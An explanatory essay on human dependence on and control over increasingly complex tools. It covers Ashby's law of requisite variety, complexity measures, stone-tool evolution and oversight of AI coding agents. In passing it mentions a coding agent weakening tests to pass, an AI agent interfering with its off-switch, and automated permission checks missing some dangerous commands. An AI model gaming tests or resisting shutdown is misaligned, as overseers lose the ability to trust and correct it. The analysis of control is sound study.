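# Human dependence on and control over increasingly capable tools

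## What does it mean to depend on a tool, and to control it?

Human dependence on tools and control over them are old subjects that several fields study under different names. In the 1940s, mathematicians and engineers founded cybernetics, the study of how machines and living things use feedback to steer themselves. Human-factors researchers study how pilots, doctors and plant operators work with equipment that does part of their job, and philosophers of technology ask how tools affect the people who use them. AI researchers took up these subjects more recently. For most of history, tools were far simpler than the people using them, but this is no longer obvious with AI systems that can work unattended for hours.

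A tool is anything made to serve a purpose, from a hand axe to an AI system. A pocket calculator does one sum when someone presses the keys. An aircraft autopilot holds the height, heading and speed that the crew selects, and makes many small corrections that nobody requests individually. An AI coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, takes an instruction in ordinary language, then reads files, writes code and runs commands until it finishes the job or gets stuck.

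The word "agent" has no settled meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces the disagreement back to the 1970s and notes that leading companies still emphasise different things. OpenAI's definition focuses on accomplishing tasks independently for a user, while Anthropic's focuses on a language model directing its own process and use of software tools. The paper treats agency as a matter of degree, with five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and coherence over time. For questions of control, autonomy matters most, and a narrower definition is enough. An agent is a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal without anyone approving each step. A calculator does not meet this definition. An autopilot acts without step-by-step approval but chooses very little, since the crew supplies its targets.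 Whether a coding agent meets the definition can depend on a setting. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that an automated check would by default replace the user's approval of each action on most of its subscription plans.

### Three kinds of dependence

People depend on a tool to the extent that, if they lost it, they could not do what they need to do without unmanageable expense or hardship. Dependence builds up in three ways. In working dependence, people routinely use the tool for a task. In skill dependence, they can no longer do the task unaided, or never learned to. In institutional dependence, organisations have set their staffing, timetables and prices on the assumption that the tool will be available. The three often develop together, so they are easy to mistake for one thing.

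A programmer with twenty years' experience who now hands most of her coding to an agent would be slower without it, and probably annoyed, but she could still do the work. She has only a working dependence on the agent, which is common. In a 2026 analysis of about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic reported that the average Claude Code user spent 20 hours a week with the tool, and that the share of GitHub projects with some agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. Neither figure measures how many of those users could still manage without the tool.

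Now take a junior programmer who learned the trade with an agent at her side and then joins a firm that bans them. She has stopped using the tool and her new employer never built anything around it, yet she still cannot do the job alone. Skill dependence can outlast the tool. The same goes for a pilot whose autopilot fails in mid-flight, since whether he can fly by hand depends on his practice and not on the equipment. (How quickly such skills fade is a question for experiments.)

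Institutional dependence can exist without anyone losing a skill or using the tool personally. Every pilot on an eleven-hour flight may fly well by hand, but the airline drew up the roster on the assumption that nobody would have to do so for the whole flight. A passenger who cannot fly and has never touched an autopilot also depends on one, because the timetable relies on it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at the payments company Klarna. In 2024 Klarna reported that an AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer-service chats. Its workforce shrank, service on unusual cases got worse, and the company went back to hiring. The people who had left still knew how to answer customers, but Klarna no longer employed enough of them. It could recover from the mistake because it could recruit again.

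None of this makes dependence bad in itself. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026), which deals with software engineers, uses "dependence" to mean something close to working dependence. It treats this as a functional adaptation, distinct from overreliance and addiction. Almost nobody regrets losing mental arithmetic, and *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) attributes this to the calculator's high reliability, the narrowness of the lost skill, and the fact that mistakes usually do little harm. Chin and colleagues similarly note that few people can light a fire by rubbing sticks together, but they rarely need to while shops sell matches. A coding agent does much worse on the same three conditions. It makes mistakes, programming is a broad skill that includes judging other people's code, and one wrong command can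 wipe out a company's records.

### Being in control

Chin, Chiodo, Müller and Snell define control in terms of what people want, rather than as a relation between a controller and a thing controlled, as in everyday speech. On their account, being in control means being able to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The goals must not be a foregone conclusion, so nobody is in control of the sunrise, and they must not be achieved by chance alone, so a lottery winner was not in control of winning. The definition applies to a person, a company or a whole species, and comes with four requirements.

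The first is the ability to set goals and to change them. Small goals serve larger ones, and holding on to a small goal can ruin the larger one. A traveller who will not leave a blocked road to the airport misses the flight and then loses the holiday. A crew whose destination has closed in fog must be able to pick another airport. Chin and colleagues point out that an organisation that has paid heavily for an AI system built around one set of goals may be reluctant to change those goals later, because it would have to change the system too.

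A control loop consists of sensing, deciding and intervening, over and over. A thermostat reads the temperature, compares it with the setting and switches the heating on or off. An autopilot does the same with altitude and speed. A failure in any one part can make the whole loop fail. On Air France Flight 447, ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors, and the false readings began a chain of events that ended in a crash.

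A working loop is still useless if the system cannot respond to enough of the disturbances it faces. This requirement is called variety, a term from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. His law of requisite variety is roughly that a controller needs a range of responses to match the range of disturbances. A heater too weak for a blizzard lacks variety, and so does a powerful heater whose thermostat takes a reading once a year. Chin and colleagues separate what a system *can* do from what it *will* do, and only the latter counts. A strong heater that its owner has capped to save fuel leaves the room as cold as a weak one would.

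The last requirement is that the goals of the parts fit the goals of the whole. Suppose a delivery company pays drivers a bonus per parcel delivered and measures delivery by barcode scans at the address. A driver can scan the parcel and keep it. Similarly, a coding agent told to make a program pass its tests could weaken the tests. Tightening the rules helps only up to a point, because rules also reduce the variety of actions the parts can take. If the company dictates every turn of the route, the driver is more obedient but cannot go round a closed road.

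Chin and colleagues write their definition of control as a function. Let f(g, s) = yes if g is a plausible goal and s is a system that can reliably bring it about. Someone is in control of g if a system s with f(g, s) = yes is available to them. The same notation can describe dependence, though they do not extend it that way. A person depends on tool t for goal g if t is part of every system s that has f(g, s) = yes and that they could turn to without unbearable expense or hardship. A person can therefore be fully in control of a goal while wholly dependent on one tool for it, and may not find out about the dependence until the tool fails.

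The definition has two weaknesses. First, someone who gives up every goal her tools cannot serve satisfies it as well as someone who reaches the goals she started with. Chin and colleagues partly address this by counting it as a failure when new goals undermine higher ones, but the higher goals can drift too. Second, the definition is very broad. They accept that people who miss a train have lost some control, and by that standard people lose control every day. The term covers both a missed train and a machine nobody can stop, so a narrower term is needed alongside it.

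### Control over a machine, and oversight of it

Control over a tool is the ability to set what it does, notice when it does something else, and change or stop it in time. Most writing on "loss of control" to AI uses this sense, which is narrower than being in control, or able to get the results one wants. It is possible to have either without the other. A delivery company that loses a truck can send another and still meet its deadlines, and a shepherd with a good dog can move the flock without commanding each sheep. Conversely, a farmer with complete command of his fields will go hungry if he cannot cook.

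Oversight means watching and reviewing what a system does. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) criticize laws and standards, including the EU's AI Act, for relying on "human oversight" without distinguishing it from control. In their account, control happens before or during operation, as part of running the system, while oversight happens afterwards or at the level of management and policy. Reading a flight recorder after a crash, for example, is purely oversight, which may protect the next flight but can't help the one that crashed. When an act is reversible, discovering it late can be good enough, as when a bank spots a fraud and reverses the payment. When an act is irreversible, oversight prevents harm only if it is connected to control, so that whoever receives a warning can act on it.

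Control does not always need a person watching. A fuel-injection pump runs too fast for anyone to supervise, so engineers build in its limits. Autopilots have approved ranges of altitude, speed and weather. This works when designers can specify the important situations in advance. Manheim and Homewood doubt that people can meaningfully oversee AI-written changes to complex software in real time, because even a system's developers often do not understand what a change will do. Tests and, in some cases, formal proofs can do part of this checking.

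Anthropic tested how well step-by-step approval works in Claude Code. It paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session, but only about 5% after fifty or more requests. Every tester was able to refuse, so control failed because most didn't notice the danger. Anthropic was testing its own product, and professionals at work may catch more than the testers did, since the testers weren't working on their own code and had less reason to be careful. But in ordinary use, people approve 97% of permission requests.

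They reject plans much more often, turning down 39% of those Claude Code presents for approval. The company's figures do not explain the gap. One possible reason is that a person can check a plan against what they wanted, but mostly can't do that with one shell command among dozens. Under the new default, users exercise control earlier. They give the task and can set rules, including absolute prohibitions, which the automated check applies during the run. Reading the log afterwards is oversight. In the test, the check still let through about one in nine dangerous commands. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user.

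### Two separate scales

Dependence on a tool and control over it vary independently. A person whose heart cannot keep its own rhythm depends almost completely on a pacemaker, but the device does not affect where she lives or what work she does, beyond making such plans possible. She cannot adjust it herself, but her cardiologist can. Nobody needs a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, and its author may be unable to stop it. People both depend on and control the autopilot on a long flight, since the timetable relies on it and the crew can disconnect it by pressing a button.

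That button also shows how the two scales can be linked. It does the same thing to the machine whoever presses it, but it is close to useless to a crew that cannot fly by hand. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, observe that handing work over to AI does not by itself disempower anyone, because people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. But people can formally keep the right to decide long after they have nothing left to replace the system with. So when does more dependence on a machine begin to mean less control over it?

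## Are tools becoming more complex than the people who use them?

People often suspect that they begin to lose control of a machine once it is more complex than they are. This assumes that people can build such a machine. The mathematician John von Neumann explained in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966) why this is less obvious than it sounds. The book includes five lectures he gave at the University of Illinois in 1949. After von Neumann's death, his editor, Arthur Burks, reconstructed them from a bad transcript and listeners' notes.

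Von Neumann noticed that it seems obvious both that a maker must be more complicated than what it makes and that simple things can give rise to more complicated ones. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes. An automaton that builds another must contain a complete description of it plus instructions for assembling it, so it should be more complicated than its product. But today's organisms descend from vastly simpler ones, which can't have carried any description of their distant descendants. By "complication" he meant how involved a thing's purposeful operations are, regardless of how intricate its internal structure is.

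To resolve the contradiction, he designed a machine on paper. It floats among loose parts and has three units. Constructor A reads a description of any machine X, written φ(X), and builds X. Copier B makes two copies of any description it is given. Controller C has B copy φ(X), then has A build X, which uses up one of the copies. C then attaches the remaining copy to X and releases them together. Now let X be A + B + C. Given φ(A + B + C), the machine builds another A + B + C and attaches a copy of that description, so the offspring can do the same.

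The description can also cover any extra device D, so that a machine without D produces offspring that have it. The added complexity comes from the description, since von Neumann held that a full description of X is as complex as X. An accidental error in the part of the description that covers D produces offspring with a modified device D′, which they pass on, while an error in the part that covers A, B or C usually makes the offspring sterile. Rocha (2025), in *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, argues that this kind of inheritance was the real aim of the design, since crystals also reproduce themselves but never become more complex.

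Von Neumann concluded that a maker with fewer than some minimum number of parts produces only things simpler than itself, a process he called "degenerative". Above that threshold, the process can become "explosive", with each generation more complex than the last. He guessed that the threshold lay in the millions of parts, drawn from a dozen or two simple kinds, though he said he had no good estimate. In a later manuscript, he promised proofs that automata can build and reproduce themselves, but he was more guarded about whether they could evolve towards more efficient types, because nobody had defined "efficiency" well enough.

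No rule of logic requires a product to be simpler than its maker, so people may be able to build tools more complex than themselves. Finding out whether they have would require measuring complexity, which von Neumann could not do: "We do not now know what complication is, or how to measure it."

### Counting parts, descriptions and states

There is still no agreed measure of complexity. The Technium's *The Arc of Complexity* reports that the physicist Seth Lloyd has counted 42 mathematical definitions, none of which can determine whether a cucumber is more complex than a Boeing 747. Three kinds of measure cover most of what people mean by complexity: the number of parts, the length of the shortest description, and variety.

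Counting parts is the crudest measure of complexity, as von Neumann acknowledged, and it shows machines quickly growing more complex. The first prototype turbojet had several hundred parts, and a modern one has over 22,000. Microsoft's Windows grew from 4–5 million lines of code in 1993 to 50 million in 2006.

It is hard to compare the complexity of tools and people by counting parts, because they have different sorts of parts. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, and the human genome has about 3 billion letters. Nvidia's Blackwell, a data-centre processor announced in 2024, has 208 billion transistors. Large AI models can have a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. By these counts, the model has the most parts, followed by the chip, the brain and the genome. But the brain also has something like 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, and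 counting those instead puts it first by a wide margin. A parameter is arguably more like a synapse than a neuron, since both set how strongly one unit affects another. Von Neumann warned that no rigorous rule exists for choosing the parts. Counts can mislead even when the parts are the same. Lilies and lungfish, for example, have about 40 times as much DNA as people do.

One measure of an object's complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that would reproduce it exactly. A trillion digits of alternating zeros and ones need only one line of code. A chip ranks much lower on this measure than it does by transistor count, because many of its transistors sit in blocks that repeat a few designs. The genome needs at most two bits per letter, or about 750 megabytes. A model with a trillion 16-bit parameters needs at most two terabytes, so it still ranks above the genome. Nobody knows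 where the brain ranks. A person's genome doesn't fully describe their brain, because an adult brain also depends on everything that person has learned.

Oddly, this measure gives pure noise the highest score. A random string has no description shorter than itself, and by this measure minced beef is more complex than the same meat in a living cow. Lloyd and Murray Gell-Mann, another physicist, proposed leaving out the random part and measuring only the regularities, which they called effective complexity. Effective complexity matches intuition better, but nobody has calculated it for a cucumber or a jet.

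Variety, the quantity in Ashby's law, is the number of distinguishable states or actions a system has, often given in bits. A light switch has two states, or one bit, and ten switches have 1,024 states, or ten bits. Unlike the other two measures, variety depends on what a system is allowed to do. A trillion-parameter model with fixed parameters has one bit of variety per answer if it can answer only yes or no. If it can write a hundred words from a vocabulary of 50,000, it has up to about 1,560 bits, even though its number of parts and the length of its shortest description stay the same.

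The ranking depends on whether complexity is measured by what an object contains, how much information would specify it, or what it can do in a given setting. Anyone who says machines have become more complex than people has to say which of these they mean.

### The recipe for a trained model

The shortest description of a large model's numbers cannot be much longer than the recipe that produced them. The model can still seem much more complicated than anything people wrote down to make it, because a team writes a training program that is tiny compared with the model and gets back a trillion numbers that nobody chose individually.

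Let w be the file of trained parameters, T the training code, D the data and s the random seed, a number that fixes the starting values and the order of the data. Running T on D with seed s produces w. The instruction "run T on D with seed s" is therefore itself a description of w, and the shortest one can be no longer. Writing K(w) for the length of the shortest description and bars for the length of each ingredient:

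K(w) ≤ |T| + |D| + |s| + c

Here c is a small constant that accounts for the instruction that combines the ingredients. The rerun must be exact, but parallel computer chips may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding, so the recipe must either fix the order or record it.

Everything on the right-hand side is short except perhaps the data. A program that learns chess by playing against itself needs no outside games, and the rules fit on a page or two, so D is almost empty. Training may still produce a network with tens of millions of parameters. The network is large if we count its parts, but its shortest description is no longer than a modest computer program plus a seed. A file of the same size filled with random numbers would have no short description, and it couldn't play chess.

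A language model's training data may be longer than its parameter file. Suppose engineers train a trillion-parameter model on 20 trillion word fragments, averaging four bytes each. The text takes up 80 terabytes and the parameters take up two. Because the parameter file is a description of itself, K(w) cannot be much more than two terabytes, and the recipe gives no tighter limit. The inequality still holds, and it shows that little of the model's complexity can come from the engineers' code, so most must come from text written by millions of people who did not intend to help build a model.

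A short recipe doesn't make the result easy to understand. It leaves out the work of following it, and training a large model can take months on thousands of processors. The Technium describes a measure for this, "logical depth", which is how long a compressed description takes to unpack. A blue whale grows from a minute quantity of DNA, but only through a great deal of time and effort. In the same way, an engineer can know every line of the training code and still have to run it to find out what the model does. (Explanations of what happens inside such models are also incomplete.)

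### Three million years of tools

Archaeologists have measured complexity over a far longer period, though only for one kind of tool. In *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, Paige and Perreault (2024) counted the steps that went into making stone tools. Each step is a distinct technique, such as hitting the stone with a hard hammer, turning it round or grinding an edge, from a list of 33 that they defined in *A Dataset Describing the Manufacturing of Stone Tools Over 3 Million Years* (2023). To estimate how complex a tool can get when nobody builds on earlier generations' work, they also examined tools made by chimpanzees and other primates, and experiments in which beginners chipped stone or the chipping was random.

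According to ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024), such tools take one to six steps. Early humans and their relatives stayed within that range until about 1.8 million years ago. Their methods took four to seven steps over the next 1.2 million years, slightly exceeding that range, and 5 to 18 steps after about 600,000 years ago. Paige and Perreault conclude that by then people depended on cumulative culture, knowledge that builds up over generations beyond what one person could invent in a lifetime. If so, long before there were machines, people relied on tools that none of them could have devised alone.

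The direction of change is more certain than its date. ScienceAlert's *A critical boom in technology* reports that the analysis covers just 62 tool-making sequences from 57 sites. The wider dataset has nothing from South America, Asia or West Africa, and most of its assemblages come from the last few thousand years. Archaeologists also tend to write up the most elaborate pieces they find. Better coverage of recent periods could by itself raise the maximum complexity recorded for them, because a larger sample is more likely to include an unusually complicated tool. Paige (2022), in *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions*, compared nearly 1,200 assemblages and dated dependence on cumulative culture to about two million years ago.

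The answer also depends on how one measures complexity. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* follows the economist Herbert Simon in considering how densely the elements of a technique interact, rather than how many there are. Under this approach, detaching a flake in the Oldowan style, an early tradition of stone toolmaking, has four nested levels of action, and a later method has six. The later method adds only one main task, preparing the surface before striking it, but the strike then depends on doing that preparation correctly.

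For more recent societies, anthropologists count the parts in whole toolkits. They call each distinct part a technounit, so a spear with a shaft, a point and a binding has three. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* looked at 40 small groups and found that larger populations had toolkits with more parts. Population size accounted for 39% of the variation. A larger group may have more inventors and is less likely to lose a technique when one expert dies.

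But the pattern does not hold everywhere. *Expanding the causal menu* describes surveys of hunter-gatherers in which the risk of food running out predicted toolkit complexity better than population density did. It also cites a review in which more than two-thirds of the tests failed to support the population explanation. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reports a laboratory experiment in which people made paper aeroplanes after seeing those of earlier participants. Flight distances improved over the generations when each person learned from one predecessor, but not when they learned from two or four. People who saw more planes may have had too much to remember.

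Tools as a whole have not become steadily more complex. *Complexity and technological evolution* points out that some studies often cited as evidence of such a trend show only that inventions accumulate and build on earlier ones, which could happen without any increase in complexity. *The Technium* notes that people make more hammers today than ever before, and that brick, stone and concrete are still the most common technologies by mass. But the gap between the most complex tools and the rest has grown. The most complex tools are the main concern for human control, though most of what people depend on each day is still fairly simple.

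### Improving a tool without understanding it

How complex a tool is doesn't determine how well people understand it. Chip designers work in layers, so someone planning a processor can use a block of a million transistors without thinking about each one. But an experiment with a very simple wheel suggests that people can keep improving a tool while hardly understanding it any better.

Researchers in Lille asked students to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible by moving a weight along each of its four spokes. The students worked in chains of five. Each had five tries, then passed the last two settings and their results to the next student. Only two things affected the speed: how far the weights sat from the hub, and where the wheel's centre of mass was. Average speed rose from about 124 metres an hour on the first student's last try to about 146 on the fifth student's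 last try, against a possible maximum of about 154. The students' understanding didn't improve. When asked which of two wheels would be faster, both the first and fifth students got about four and a half of ten pairs right, somewhat better than guessing.

In another version, the students also passed on a written theory, but this did not make the wheels noticeably faster. Most of the theories were incomplete or wrong, and inheriting a partial explanation narrowed what students tried. A student who inherited a theory about the distance of the weights learned more about that and less about balance.

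Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, doubt that the students were learning so little. A team in Lyon had already run a partial replication and concluded that technical reasoning does matter. Högberg and colleagues then ran a third version in Gothenburg with 90 participants. The wheels got faster again, but the written theories also improved through the first four generations, and better theories went with faster wheels. Scores on the test of paired wheels were unrelated to either, probably because participants had practised building wheels and the test asked them to compare two finished ones.

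The Gothenburg result makes it hard to claim that the wheel improved without any understanding. In Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, Olivier Morin, who was not involved in the Lille study, similarly argues that the students had some understanding, though imperfect, and didn't tinker at random. This leaves the weaker claim that people can bring a device close to its best performance with a poor grasp of why it works. Even that is notable for a wheel with two relevant variables, and a modern aircraft engine has many more.

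People are also poor judges of how much they understand. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zips and locks, then to write out step by step how each one works. People lowered their ratings after trying to explain the devices. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. It may come from confusing the ability to use a thing with the ability to explain it. The illusion is usually harmless, because people can use a zip without being able to explain it. It matters more when a person has to decide whether to trust a machine's output, because the decision then depends partly on how well they think they understand the machine.

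### One person or a whole society

The complexity scientist Samuel Arbesman argues in his book *Overcomplicated* (2016) that many technologies are now too complex for any one person to understand, including the experts who build them. Complexity builds up as engineers add to old systems instead of replacing them, write special rules for rare cases, and connect systems that were built separately. Eventually a change in one place has effects elsewhere that nobody expected. Arbesman suggests studying such systems as a biologist studies an animal, by collecting examples of odd behaviour and testing small parts, without waiting for a complete theory.

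A group of people can understand a machine that none of them fully understands alone. One engineer knows an aircraft's engines, another its wing and a third its software, and between them they may know the whole aircraft fairly well. Perreault makes the same point about culture in general, which he says is too complex for individuals to invent on their own. On this view, it is unfair to compare a tool with one person, because the tool is the work of a society and should be compared with that society.

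Counting everyone's combined knowledge of a tool is right for some purposes and misleading for others. The relevant knowledge is held by the people who can act together in the time available. For repairing or redesigning an aircraft, that includes whatever the engineers can assemble over months. When an alarm sounds at night over the ocean, it includes only what two pilots know and can find out in the next few minutes, because the engineer who could explain the fault may be asleep on another continent.

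Shared knowledge also has to be taught, or it disappears. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* cites experiments suggesting that many later stone tools would be difficult or impossible to learn to make alone or just by watching. For the early period, Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, found no gap between dated African sites long enough to suggest that people had forgotten how to make stone tools. In the Gothenburg experiment, by contrast, the fifth participant in each chain knew that nobody would read their theory, and the theories got worse, which Högberg and colleagues attribute to a lack of motivation. A small laboratory effect is weak evidence about whole societies, but it suggests that understanding could decline while a tool goes on working, because people no longer have anyone to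 explain it to.

### How the gap may change

The complexity gap is the difference in complexity between people and a tool on a stated measure. A human brain still has about a hundred times as many synapses as a trillion-parameter model has parameters. On this measure, the gap will narrow as long as developers build larger models, but they might stop. In one scenario in The Technium, complexity levels off because people can't handle more or have no use for it, just as nobody wants a keyboard too small for human fingers.

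Tools could also become more complex than people, and by some measures they already have. The Blackwell chip has more transistors than a brain has neurons. By other measures, nobody will be able to tell when tools overtake people, because there is no description of a brain to compare them with. There is therefore unlikely to be a single date when machines become more complex than people. The Technium predicts no limit to how complex the most complex technology will become, but expects most technology to stay simple.

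People might still keep pace by using machines to understand other machines. A programmer can ask an AI system to explain unfamiliar code, and a mathematician can have software check a proof line by line. But the software can confirm that a theorem is true without the mathematician understanding why.

Theoretical computer scientists are already responding to the risk that researchers will use AI to write papers they don't understand. STOC, one of the field's leading conferences, has adopted experimental rules for 2027 that allow authors to use AI but require every submission to include a video of an author explaining the work. The programme committee said that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Although the rules also limit each author to five papers and make submissions public, the public list showed 1,665 submissions in November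 2026, compared with about 800 at each of the two previous conferences. These figures don't show how many authors fail to understand their own results, and submissions may have risen for other reasons too. But a correct paper no longer proves that its authors understand it, and the committee thought the risk serious enough to ask every author for proof.

A video can show that an author understands a proof. Requiring the same of everyone who depends on a complicated machine would be much harder, and it may not be necessary for control. In von Neumann's design for a self-reproducing machine, controller C directs the whole machine even though it cannot build or copy anything itself. It only starts the constructor A and the copier B in the right order, joins their products and separates them from the original machine.

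## Must a controller be as complex as the thing it controls?

Ashby's law of requisite variety is narrower than the claim that a controller must be at least as complex as the system it tries to control, and it leaves a simple controller with more options than people often suppose. Gershenson (2014) bases the broader claim on Ashby's law in *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization*. If he is right, people lose control of a tool once it becomes more complex than they are, and von Neumann's controller C should not be able to direct anything more complicated than itself. The law also appears in arguments that nobody could control a very capable AI.

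### Twelve currents and three rudder settings

Ashby, a psychiatrist, set out the law in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) as a game for two players. D, the disturbance, picks a row of a table. R, the regulator, sees the row and picks a column. The entry where the row and column cross is the outcome. R tries to keep the outcomes within an acceptable set, whatever row D picks.

Ashby assumed that no outcome appears twice in the same column. This means that if R gives the same response to two different disturbances, two different outcomes follow. The number of outcomes then cannot be less than the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses:

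outcomes ≥ disturbances / responses

Suppose a ferry crosses a river to a jetty, and the current carries it a whole number of metres downstream, from 0 to 11, so there are 12 possible disturbances. The pilot can see how strong the current is and has three rudder settings, which bring the ferry back upstream by 0, 4 or 8 metres. Under any one setting, different currents land the ferry in different places, as Ashby assumes. The pilot uses the 0-metre setting for currents of 0 to 3 metres, the 4-metre setting for 4 to 7, and the 8-metre setting for 8 to 11. The ferry then lands 0, 1, 2 or 3 metres downstream of the jetty, so there are four possible outcomes.

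No plan can reduce the number of possible landing places below four. The pilot has only three settings for 12 currents, so she must use at least one setting for four or more currents, and the ferry lands in a different place with each of them. To land in the same place every time, she would need 12 settings.

In bits, the division becomes a subtraction. Twelve disturbances come to log₂ 12 ≈ 3.585 bits and three responses to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits. The difference is 2 bits, or four outcomes. With V for variety in bits, the law is:

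V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

Doubling the number of rudder settings can therefore remove at most one more bit. Ashby pointed out that no invention or experiment could overturn this limit, because it concerns how a table can be filled in and does not depend on what machines are made of.

To get a good result, the pilot needs the right responses as well as enough of them. If the three settings brought the ferry back by 0, 1 and 2 metres, she could still limit it to four landing places, but they would be 0, 3, 6 and 9 metres from the jetty.

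*Core and Periphery as Closed-System Precepts for Engineering General Intelligence* (Cody, Shadab and colleagues, 2022) applies to AI a version of the law that weights each state by its probability. Twelve equally likely currents still have 3.585 bits of variety. If one current occurs on 89% of days and the other eleven on 1% each, the variety drops to about 0.88 bits. The pilot's job is then much easier on average, but if one of the rare currents can sink the ferry, the average is a poor guide to how many responses she needs.

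### Staying at the mooring

Now suppose the pilot can also leave the ferry at its mooring. The ferry then stays put whatever the current. Ashby's assumption fails for this response because every outcome in its column is the same.

He allowed for such cases. If each outcome appears k times in every column, the law becomes:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − log₂ k − V(responses)

For a pilot who can only stay at the mooring, k is 12 and the variety of her responses is zero. The minimum variety of outcomes is 3.585 − 3.585 − 0 = 0 bits, which means a single outcome. She doesn't need to look at the river. If she chooses each morning between sailing and staying, the choice takes one bit.

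Ashby contrasted a tortoise, whose shell reduces the effect of bites, blows and falls alike to almost nothing, with an unarmoured fencer, who must see each thrust coming and meet it with the right parry. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a web page on Ashby's principle, accounts for such passive protection by subtracting a constant for buffering. Switching a machine off resembles the shell's protection, since a cleaner can unplug a server without knowing what it was computing or what had gone wrong.

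The law therefore limits fine control. A much simpler party can still have coarse control, but using it means that people lose whatever the machine was doing for them. The ferry is safe at its mooring, but nobody gets across the river, and each cancelled crossing does more harm once a town relies on the boat.

Coarse control also needs a safe state to stop in. If the pilot cuts the engine halfway across, the ferry drifts wherever the current takes it, and 12 currents again lead to 12 outcomes. An aircraft in flight has the same problem. The response must also work under every disturbance. If one of the 12 currents is a flood that tears out the mooring, tying up no longer leads to the same outcome in every current. A capable AI agent poses a new form of this second problem, because the agent itself might interfere with the switch.

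### Large machines with small controls

Ashby thought that control is usually difficult because of the variety of the disturbances, and that size by itself does not make a system hard to control. People confuse size with variety because a system with more parts tends to have more that can go wrong.

In one of W. Ross Ashby's exercises, a ship's telegraph can signal one of nine speeds to the engine room at most once every five seconds, and the wheel can take any of fifty positions each second. That comes to (log₂ 9)/5 + log₂ 50, or about 6.3 bits a second, regardless of how many pipes and rivets are in the hull. Experience shows this is normally enough to steer the ship through gusts, traffic and shoals.

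Repetition helps even more. Ashby imagined a heated water bath that faces one of three disturbances at a time: a cold draught, sunshine, or someone putting a cold object in it. A run of 400 disturbances has 3⁴⁰⁰ possible sequences, a number with 191 digits, so nobody could prepare a separate plan for each. Yet a simple device with three responses can handle them all, because it deals with one disturbance at a time and each is one of the same three. Ashby called a regularity like this a constraint. If a controller cannot grow and nobody will accept a worse result, Ashby thought, finding a constraint is the only option left.

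Gershenson follows the complexity scientist Yaneer Bar-Yam in treating variety as a synonym for complexity, and so he wrongly moves from the variety of the situations to the complexity of the thing under control. He is right that, in his example, a factory robot that must fit four types of screw needs at least four responses, or six if the factory adds two more types. But that minimum depends on how many types the robot must tell apart. The manufacturer could make each screw far more intricate without the robot needing another response.

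### Does a controller need a model?

In 1970, Roger Conant and Ashby published a theorem that seems to set a stricter requirement for controllers. In *On Controllability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2020) quotes its conclusion that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible "must be isomorphic with the system being regulated". Two things are isomorphic if their parts match one to one. The theorem therefore seems to imply that people would need a complete mental copy of a machine to control it well.

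The proof establishes much less, namely that the best and simplest policy has one response for each state of the river. Conant and Ashby called this rule a model of the system. Suppose the pilot faces the same current on two days and uses different rudder settings. If the ferry lands in different places, she could make its landings more predictable by always using one of those settings. If it lands in the same place, the second setting is an unnecessary complication.

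But the rule can give different states the same response. The pilot's plan uses one setting for four currents, so it does not match the river one to one. Even "always stay at the mooring" would count as a model of the river, because it gives one response for each state, although it contains no information about the river. The theorem doesn't require the controller to predict or understand anything. It also covers only controllers that are both optimal and as simple as possible, and most working controllers are neither. The theorem doesn't prove that a decision-maker needs a good model of its surroundings, including the later effects of its actions, though that is sensible advice and Chin and colleagues cite the theorem for it.

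John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, repaired the theorem by changing the set-up. In his version, the controller first receives data about the system and stores what it needs in a memory. It learns which goal to pursue only afterwards. Suppose the possible goals are varied enough that, whenever two sets of data imply different things about the system's state, some goal would require different actions. Then the memory must preserve everything the data imply about that state, which is the probability distribution P(S | X), where S is the state and X the data.

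Suppose the pilot reads the river reports at dawn and has only her notes to work from when her orders arrive at noon. If the only order she could get is to stay at the mooring, her notebook can be blank. If she might be told to land at any of thirty jetties, tow a barge or search for a swimmer, she should write down nearly everything. The repaired theorem does require a model in the ordinary sense of the word, but the requirement comes from the range of things she may have to do. A person who only needs to be able to stop a machine can therefore know very little about it.

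### Bits of knowledge and bits of control

Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd, the physicist who counted definitions of complexity, put a price on knowing more. In their result, which Yampolskiy also quotes, each bit of information that a controller gathers about a system can reduce the uncertainty about that system by at most one bit beyond what the controller could have achieved blind:

reduction in uncertainty ≤ best blind reduction + information gathered

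For example, suppose a lamp in another room is equally likely to be on or off, which is one bit of uncertainty, and has a single button that reverses its state. Pressing the button without looking leaves the lamp equally likely to be on or off. Someone who looks first gains one bit of information, and by pressing only if the lamp is on, can use it to remove that bit of uncertainty and make sure the lamp ends up off.

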